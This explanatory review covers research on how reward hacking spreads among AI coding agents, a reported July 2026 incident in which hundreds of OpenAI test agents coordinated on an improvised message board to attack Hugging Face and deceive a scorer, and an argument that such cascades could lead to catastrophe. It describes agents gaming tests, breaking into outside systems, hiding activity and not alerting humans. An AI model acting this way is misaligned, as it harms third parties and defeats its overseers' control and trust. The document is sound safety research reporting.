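*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write special code for particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making that test pass.

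Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file. The file listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round the file was empty, so agents had nothing to copy, yet 33% of them cheated.

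A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it. In threshold-model terms, the sentence greatly increased the number of instigators. Someone who only compared teams with single agents might have attributed the cheating to the presence of other agents.

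### One example is usually enough

Vaid next used fixed versions of the shared file with different numbers of accepted cheats. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

If each agent has a fixed threshold, 9% of the gpt-4.1 agents are instigators, 77% have a threshold of one, 8% have a threshold of two or three, and the remaining 6% would need more examples or would never join. The first example accounts for about 93% of the rise in cheating between zero and three examples with gpt-5.6-luna, 91% with gpt-4.1 and 80% with gpt-5.6-terra. This pattern is much closer to simple contagion than to complex contagion, which needs several sources. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never joined, and it reported the faulty test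 in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

The thresholds are approximate, because each agent's choice is partly random. A rate of 58% could mean that 58% of the agents are sure to cheat after one example, that every agent has a 58% chance of cheating, or that some problems are more tempting than others.

Agents don't seem to treat each example as an independent temptation. One example of an accepted cheat roughly halved the share of honest gpt-5.6-terra agents, from 83% to 42%. If the second and third examples had each halved it again, about 89% of agents would have cheated after three, but only 68% did. This is likely because one example is enough to prompt cheating for some combinations of agent and problem, while three are too few for others.

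Even a low rate of instigation can matter in a team when one example has so much influence. If each of 16 gpt-4.1 agents has an independent 9% chance of cheating without an example, the chance that at least one cheats is 78%. Once the others see that cheat marked as accepted, we would expect about 86% of them to cheat in the next round. Tests of one agent at a time would show only that the model obeys the rule 91% of the time.

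Other models respond more gradually. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a flawed grading program until they cheated. Another 2026 study, by Vaid, Muralimohan and colleagues, also began by inducing one agent to cheat. Hu and colleagues then showed code from their cheating models to 14 others that had not had this training. The examples came from different problems, so an agent had to adapt the cheat to its own. The table shows how often five of the models did so when the examples came from the more influential of two trained cheaters.

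| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Qwen3-235B's steady rise looks more like complex contagion. GPT-5.5 seemed immune unless it could try again after failing. When its first attempt failed, it went on to copy the cheat about 15% of the time with three examples and 25% with ten.

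The ranking of companies also reversed. Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5 here, but in Vaid's experiments every OpenAI model followed an accepted cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The versions and tasks differed, so neither result shows that one company's models are generally more resistant. A model's threshold seems to depend on the situation, as a rioter's does.

### Networks of 256 agents

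Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread beyond a small team. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

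Vaid compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, with networks whose links were random. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. Simple contagion would also spread further in random networks, whereas membership of Centola's health forum spread further in clustered ones. But Vaid had too few networks to be confident of the difference.

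The planted cheater did not start all the cheating. Even if its six neighbours had all copied it at once, they would have made up only about 3% of the agents. Vaid found that some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and suspected that they were reacting to honest code that kept failing. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the file was empty. Some of the cheating in the networks may therefore have come from a common cause, the impossible test, as well as from spread between neighbours.

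On a second problem, the planted cheat did not spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so the result doesn't show whether a cheater would stop cheating when given a new one. The rise to 30% occurred on a single problem, and we don't know how many others would produce a similar rise.

In a different experiment, Vaid tested whether agents carry cheating over to new work. Agents worked on one problem and then, in the same conversation, on a second with an empty shared file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with figures of 39% and 32%.

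### Rejected cheats and honest warnings

In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the shared file marked it as rejected, though fewer did so than when the file marked it as accepted. The copying rate fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheating code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too.

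Warnings from honest agents worked much better, provided they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater worked with six teammates, and none of the code was labelled. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two messages. But once the shared file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% who cheated after the same warning when the cheat was unlabelled.

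Warnings in the team chat clearly reduced cheating, but a note above an honest agent's code in the shared file made no clear difference. In the large networks, where a quarter of the agents were planted to be honest, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when those agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

YS's lone dissenters had much less success persuading agents to oppose an unpopular policy. Vaid's honest agents had an advantage because the rule they cited was already in everyone's instructions, so they only had to remind the others of an obligation rather than change their opinions.

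### A teammate's confession

The other November paper, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), tests an old claim in criminology that people learn to break rules from their companions. In studies of people, this influence is hard to separate from the tendency of delinquents to choose delinquent friends. AI agents do not choose their teammates, so the researchers could assign them at random. The teammates described what they had done but showed no code.

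The experiment used 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a scripted fourth member. Across seven models, this made 1,260 agents, not counting the scripted members. Each agent had its own programming task with one test that contradicted the specification. After all the agents had run their tests once, the scripted member either said in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or said nothing.

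When their teammate was silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The share rose to 66.2% when the teammate cheated and fell to 55.7% when the teammate was honest. Both differences were statistically significant, but the results varied widely between models.

| Model | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate | Honest teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
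| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 98% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 90% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each condition had 420 agents. The cheating teammate led to 14 more cheats than the silent one, and the honest teammate led to 30 fewer. DeepSeek agents accounted for 12 of the increase and 20 of the decrease. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a teammate can strongly influence DeepSeek, but much weaker evidence about the other models.

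Ozer and colleagues conclude that teammates influenced only models that had not yet decided whether to cheat. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the wrong answer into its code before its first test run, and it submitted without reading the chat. Only 20% of DeepSeek and Qwen agents had done so. Gemini fits this explanation less well. Just 3% of its agents had cheated by their first test run, and nearly all of them read the teammate's message, so the teammate had a chance to influence them. Yet almost all of them cheated later, even after the honest message.

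The experiment showed a scripted teammate influencing unscripted agents, but no clear spread among the three unscripted agents in each team, so it is not evidence of a cascade. The unscripted agents were told not to discuss their tasks, and only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another unscripted agent posted, 30 of the 46 that read such a post cheated (65%), compared with 15 of the 25 that did not read one (60%).

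### Why the two results differ so much

Vaid's agents saw working code marked as accepted, while the agents in Ozer and colleagues' teams read a remark in a chat. The code contained a usable solution and the label was evidence that it would pass, whereas the remark was only a teammate's word. When Vaid had the cheater praise its own approach in the team chat, next to its unlabelled code, 53 of 84 agents cheated, about as many as the 54 who cheated without the praise. An honest message in the same chat cut the number to 18.

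Cheating also had less room to rise in the teams of Ozer and colleagues. The researchers told the agent that it had already failed three times and that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed, much like the sentence that had produced so many instigators in Vaid's teams. They forbade editing the test file but, unlike Vaid, did not explicitly forbid writing special code for a particular test. Under these conditions GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, even with a silent teammate. In Vaid's experiments the same model sometimes followed the rule when it had not seen an accepted cheat, so there was room for it to cheat more after seeing one, and it did.

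The average effect in the second paper is small partly because many agents had already cheated without a teammate's influence and many others never would, so it doesn't show that agents are hard to influence. In both papers, an honest message had a larger effect than a cheater's endorsement.

### Norm, permission or method

An agent that cheats after a teammate has cheated may have learned that the team behaves this way, that nobody will object, or how to make the test pass. The best remedy depends on which it learned. Hiding the teammate's code should keep other agents from copying the method, while visibly overruling the first cheat should show them that cheating isn't allowed.

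Some agents clearly learn a method. When Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Agents could also learn a method from a rejected cheat, which may be why so many copied one. But learning a method cannot explain much of DeepSeek's response to its teammates in the other experiment. With a silent teammate, 78% of DeepSeek agents worked out how to cheat by themselves, and the honest teammate's message did not take away that ability.

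Permission explains more of the cheating than example does. Vaid's sentence about acceptance led agents to cheat with no example to copy, and reversing an acceptance reduced copying even though the code stayed in view. But agents could also infer from "accepted" what would earn a pass, so they may have been responding to the reward. In another of Vaid's experiments, the shared file included a note that the test was faulty. The note did not change what would pass, so agents interested only in passing should have ignored it. Instead, cheating fell from 86% to 44% with gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% with gpt-5.6-terra, though only from 95% to 81% with gpt-5.6-luna.

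The evidence that agents adopt a group norm comes mostly from what they wrote. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, 13.7% of the agents that cheated after a teammate's confession called cheating normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of the cheaters with a silent teammate. Among DeepSeek's cheaters, the figures were 36% and 2%. Several mentioned "the team norm", although the team had existed for only a few minutes and its other members had mostly been silent. But most of these agents would have cheated anyway, and may have used the teammate's words as an excuse. Vaid found that gpt-4.1 agents cheated nearly as often (80% versus 86%) when the file stated that it only described what teammates had done.

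Agents may also learn what happens to others who break a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models that chose suppliers for a company under an environmental regulation that made the lawful choice nearly twice as expensive. When enforcement was weak, news that another company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit generally lowered compliance, but the drop was significant in only two models.

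A fine can signal that the rule matters, that breaking it is expensive, or both. Okamoto and colleagues accept that their results fit several theories of why people obey the law. Similarly, hearing that police had arrested people in the next street could change both rioters' fear of arrest and their sense of what others will tolerate.

Permission has the best experimental support, and seeing a method makes that permission easier to act on. There is less evidence for anything like the shared identity that Reicher found in St Pauls, where the crowd copied attacks on the police but not on a bus. None of these experiments tested whether agents in one team would copy a cheat against one target but not another.

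### When honest work crowds out the cheating

Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat should spread through a population of agents that learn from one another's successful code. Suppose a small share x of the code that has passed is cheating. An agent that reads k pieces of it has a chance of about kx of seeing one cheat. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ, about kθx of all attempts will produce new cheats. Meanwhile a share u of attempts will pass without any cheat to copy. The new share of cheating code is therefore about kθx/u, which means that cheating is multiplied in each round by

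R = kθ / u.

If agents read five examples and copy a lone cheat 10% of the time, R is 0.63 when they can solve 80% of the problems themselves and 1.25 when they can solve 40%. Cheating dies out in the first case and grows in the second, because the dividing line is 1, as in Watts's cascade condition. Unlike Watts's condition, this one also depends on u, the share of problems agents can solve themselves. More capable agents can be safer even if they are just as willing to cheat, because their honest solutions make up more of the examples that others see.

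On Vaid's problems, no honest code could pass the visible tests. With u at or near zero, the accepted examples are almost all cheats, so even a slight tendency to copy them is enough for cheating to spread. Those experiments therefore show how cheating spreads under nearly the worst conditions.

Hu and colleagues arranged agents in chains, each learning from the passing code of the one before, with the original cheater present only at the start. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating. On problems that a model solved no more than half the time, cheating survived in several chains. One kind of cheating even grew in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, as comments in the code justified it more often and more persuasively. Agents later in the chain had no direct contact with the original cheater, so of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a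 human rumour that becomes more persuasive as people repeat it.

### Passing misbehaviour on through memory

Unlike a crowd, which disperses, an agent can leave notes and files for whoever works there next. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested what agents do when they inherit harmful work already under way. On ordinary versions of 20 tasks, agents on each of four model set-ups took a prohibited action in at most one task. When they received a history in which another agent was about to take that action, and a message telling them to continue, they took it in 40% to 95% of tasks. When asked directly for the same action, they took it less often, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

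Like many rioters, these agents rarely started a violation but often continued one. Wu and colleagues made the histories with a model they had modified to misbehave, and they tested a single handover. They say they have not shown a cascade. Twenty ordinary tasks are far too few to measure how often an agent would start a violation on its own.

Agents can pass goals on to later agents. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not yet achieve. They then tested whether it would leave the goal in its stored memory for a later agent with ordinary instructions. Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, the later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated it outright, and in 18% when those instructions described only what the first agent valued. Some goals survived 100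 sessions of unrelated work.

Nothing spread when the first agent's instructions left out the bad goal. The experiment therefore shows how a goal can persist once an agent has it, but not how often an agent would acquire one without being told to.

Beliefs can also spread through memory, although harmful ones spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed an agent with a cause to promote in a team of six assigned to write software. They had refined its instructions over many rounds to make the cause as contagious as possible. Concern for whales spread easily. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold in three models but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few causes spread far when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest, and adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions stopped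 nearly all of them.

Stored memory is harder to protect. In one set of runs by Das and colleagues, the first agent's goal reached and influenced a later agent 71% of the time. Adding an AI auditor that checked each note before saving it cut this to 34%. When they removed the memory tool altogether, the first agent often wrote its goal into an ordinary file instead, and in 11% of runs a later agent found it there and acted on it.

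## How 700 OpenAI agents came to join one attack

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing turned from their assigned tasks to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login details that people had left exposed online, and flaws in several companies' software, to enter systems they were not meant to reach. Some also practised falsifying the records of their own actions. This rule-breaking was on a much larger scale than in the experiments on copied cheating. Nobody had arranged it, whereas in the experiments researchers chose what each agent saw.

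The fullest account of why the agents joined is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning each agent wrote out beforehand, a more detailed record than anyone has for a human riot.

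### From one message to 1,200 agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent must use one specified flaw to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw cannot lead to the flag. The test's developers put the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%).

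From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, and some could run for days. Late on 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal software store, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

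Other agents in the same test had opened a board about five hours before this one, by a different method, but far fewer agents used it. Nobody has explained why. The second board may have been easier to find, or a few active agents may have happened to join it early on.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by simply submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so hundreds of them spent the following days looking for ways to deceive it.

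The mistake lasted partly because an agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that tried the flag could not easily tell the others what happened. Agents that arrived later also learned about the supposed check from those already on the board. This is a little like an information cascade, except that the error began with a document many of the agents could read for themselves.

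Some agents aimed to learn more about the scorer from material stored at Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working login details and posted them. At about 04:40 on 11 July (all times are UTC) the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and another agent repeated it and posted the method. The number of attackers began to climb steeply around 06:00. The busiest hour was 08:00 to 09:00, when 100 agents joined. By the afternoon, most of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

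### What the percentages are percentages of

Accounts of the incident use several totals, and the share of agents that joined depends heavily on which one is meant.

| Group | Number | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | Tens of thousands | All agents in these ExploitGym runs |
| On the board | About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board from 8 to 13 July |
| In the attack | About 700 | Agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for example by searching for login details |
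| There beforehand | 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began |
| Busiest hour | 100 | Agents that joined the attack between about eight and nine on 11 July |

Of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, 700 (about 58%) took part in the attack. Among the 533 that were already on the board, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of the breakthrough, though some may have taken part only briefly before moving on to something else. The overall share is lower because the 1,200 cover almost a week, and some of those agents had stopped running before the attack began.

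If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents launched. Most of the rest never used the board, so we don't know what they would have done there, and we can't conclude that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company if they saw others doing it.

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so each of these was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. It brought together agents that were stuck and had plenty of time left, much as Allport thought crowds bring together people who already share the same inclinations.

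### Did they join because others had?

The attack spread quickly, as a threshold model would predict, and agents that found the board once it was under way joined very quickly too. Many seem to have taken up whatever work was going on without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond what it had been asked to do, but it treated its peers' participation as a reason to carry on, which is how a threshold works: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

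But participation jumped after the agents learned of a method that worked, and that news would have made the attack more attractive even to an agent that didn't care what its peers were doing. Hundreds of agents were already on the board by 10 July and had the login details, but only about a fifth of them were working on Hugging Face when they learned of the method.

In Granovetter's terms, the news may have lowered every agent's threshold at once, as a sheriff's promise to stay home would lower the thresholds of people outside a jail. Some agents would then join immediately and others would follow them. Or each agent may have joined when it read the news, regardless of how many others had joined. Either way, the number of agents taking part would rise steeply over a few hours. The newcomers' behavior doesn't show which happened, because they found the method and the crowd at the same time.

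Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list the reason or reasons each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain login details or computing resources to share | 66 |
| To see what might turn up | 44 |
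| Because of an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers or return a favour | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Their own scores seem to have mattered much more to them than their peers did. But the list has no category for joining because others had joined, which is different from wanting to help them. An agent that wanted information about the scorer might have thought an attack was an acceptable way to get it only because hundreds of others were attacking. The investigators also had no time to check the model's classifications carefully.

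The transcripts could probably show more. For many agents, they should show roughly when the agent read about the method, how many others it could see taking part, and when it joined. If agents that had known about the method for the same length of time joined sooner when they saw more participants, that would be good evidence of copying. Wijk and colleagues did not report this comparison. They also could not give the method to a lone agent and see what it did, because OpenAI had blocked access to the main model, even for its own researchers.

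Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that agents treated the attack as a strategic substitute, leaving the work to others as some Hong Kong students may have left the marching. Agents could have done this because everyone could read the results on the board, but they freely posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks.

Some agents even volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. These volunteers usually had little time left or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining time, weighed that against fairness, and apparently went ahead.

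### Coordinators

The attack was only partly leaderless, if "leaderless" means that nobody directs the participants. On 9 July an agent arrived on the board with the same task as its founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the new agent began to divide up the work of deceiving the scorer. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

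That agent played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents took over the coordination and assigned jobs. An AI analysis identified eleven main coordinators. As the table shows, only a quarter of the agents that joined in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

No human had appointed the coordinators, who most resemble the ringleaders Garland found in lynch mobs. But agents may have been more likely to act on a coordinator's request than people in a crowd are to act on a shout. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some settings, and one researcher suggested to the investigators that this could explain why agents did what others on the board asked.

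Nobody planned the attack before the tests began, but most participants shared the aim of getting past the scorer. In that respect they were more like a group with one grievance than like rioters with mixed motives.

### Copies of one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When the company reviewed the training records, it found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to contact one another even when the official tool was switched off. Training had then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

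So these agents probably had low thresholds before any of them saw the board. That makes the incident weaker evidence about AI agents in general, since another company's model might have ignored the first message. The incident also bears on whether near-identical copies would all stay out or all join. At first, about a fifth of the agents worked on Hugging Face while the others pursued different ways to cheat. After the breakthrough, nearly all of them joined.

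The setting also mattered. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards and instructions it gives its public products. In later preliminary experiments, adding the standard instructions and software of its coding product cut the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. It has an interest in calling the combination rare, but the experiments suggest that the same model can be much less likely to join an attack in a different setting.

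### What some agents would not do

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that saw another's activity on Hugging Face, judged it malicious and kept away. A second agent found it could delete or restart the company's machines and decided not to, but kept using the stolen login details.

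In another case the agents held back together. One agent considered using a system that agents had broken into to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the login details and the method of attack.

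This resembles the crowd in St Pauls, which stoned police cars but not a bus. The agents found it acceptable to attack a company's servers but not to approach a stranger in a misleading way. However, a single exchange is little evidence of how firm that limit was.

No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if that were the right place to report it. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 had the option of reporting the faulty test and did so.

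### How it ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, because two batches that had started at different times stopped together, but they do not know what that process was. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, and activity fell. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

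Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI found no evidence until 20 July that its own agents might be responsible. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model had used material that the earlier ones left behind to get further into OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert. OpenAI then halted the ExploitGym tests, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model.

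As in Itaewon, there had been warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier improvised message board, and that on-call staff let the test continue. After further trouble in early July, OpenAI paused some tests and moved to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the old messages. It started again on 7 July. The company says the leaders of its incident response did not grasp at the time how significant the communication between agents was. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board as early as late May, and neither stopped the work nor told anyone more senior.

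### How far the investigation can be trusted

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their seven agreed questions did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

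The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote word for word. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

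Their dependence on AI is a more serious problem for judging motives. Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators took some time to notice Sol's errors, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

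The basic course of events is fairly well established, because it rests largely on dated messages and the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample to the agents that wrote them. The counts of motives are much less certain. Some critics objected that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI chose the dates and questions it covered and could edit the result. That criticism of the arrangement is fair, but the findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

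Cotra was struck mainly by how much effort the agents put into the scorer after they already had the answers. In the same Axios article, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it. Cotra thinks companies will lose if they rely only on stronger barriers, because more capable agents with the same motives will find new gaps. On this view, the priority is to change what makes agents want to cheat.

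### Message boards elsewhere

Agents from other companies have also improvised ways to communicate. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* describes cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a shared message board. They left instructions and files that later agents used. The habit is therefore unlikely to come only from how OpenAI trained one model.

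Agents believed to be OpenAI's have done the same on the open internet. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of them traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki, and that volunteers have since found more such sites. Sharing answers is a much smaller step than attacking a company, and these cases do not show how many agents would attack one. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a closer parallel at Google DeepMind, where cheating spread suddenly among 100 agents working on mathematics problems and some of the other agents tried to counter it.

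## From riots to AI catastrophe: the argument, premise by premise

OpenAI's agents wanted little more than to pass a test, and the harm they did in July was limited. The argument from riots to catastrophe is that a similar process could do far more harm. It has five premises:

1. Many AI agents sometimes break their instructions or act against their developers' wishes, without one goal that they pursue in every context.
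2. These agents can see what other agents do.
3. Seeing others misbehave makes an agent more likely to misbehave too.
4. The separate acts add up to one very large harm.
5. This happens faster than anyone can correct it.

The conclusion is that a catastrophe, such as millions of deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI, does not require agents that hold a goal across contexts.

This conclusion is only that such a catastrophe is possible, so it is enough that the five premises could all be true together. Showing that one is likely would take much more, because even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only 33%.

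### Who has argued this

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation came closest to this argument in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). Anderson observes that many classic accounts of existential risk concern agents with the same hidden goal in every context, but thinks misalignment that appears only in some contexts can also be dangerous, because "when one instance becomes misaligned in-context, other instances are likely to follow". A large group of agents could then make a "sudden turn". Misbehaviour might spread from agent to agent, as in premises 2 and 3, or something in a shared environment might affect many agents at once.

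*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) had already described most parts of this argument. It warns that an AI system may "function as intended locally while contributing to significant harms globally". Its risk factors include malfunctions that spread through networks, failures common to agents built on the same model, and feedback loops.

AI safety researchers have also long discussed a cascade of automation failures, in which a local shock makes a few automated systems fail. Those failures widen the disturbance and push other systems into conditions not covered in their training. The best-known version also includes systems that seek influence and keep it after the crisis, so it depends partly on systems having lasting goals.

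Gizmodo compared the July agents to people swept up in a mob. That comparison covers only the first three premises.

### Do the failures have a direction?

Agents clearly do break rules. It is less clear whether their failures are as directionless as the first premise suggests.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent beings behave less coherently. The evidence was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, although the six who ranked coherence disagreed widely.

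Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of which comes from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

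This share rose on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. In a summary of the work, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

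A forum post by RobertM, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure reveals little about goals. A model that is nearly always right but makes a few random errors would count as highly incoherent, while a rock would count as coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the conclusion. For example, questions that take longer are usually also harder, though Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter answers to the same question.

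The experiments also ran each attempt separately. Agents that err in different directions when working alone might err in the same direction once they can see one another, which is the third premise. The hot mess results therefore provide some support for the first premise and almost no evidence about the others.

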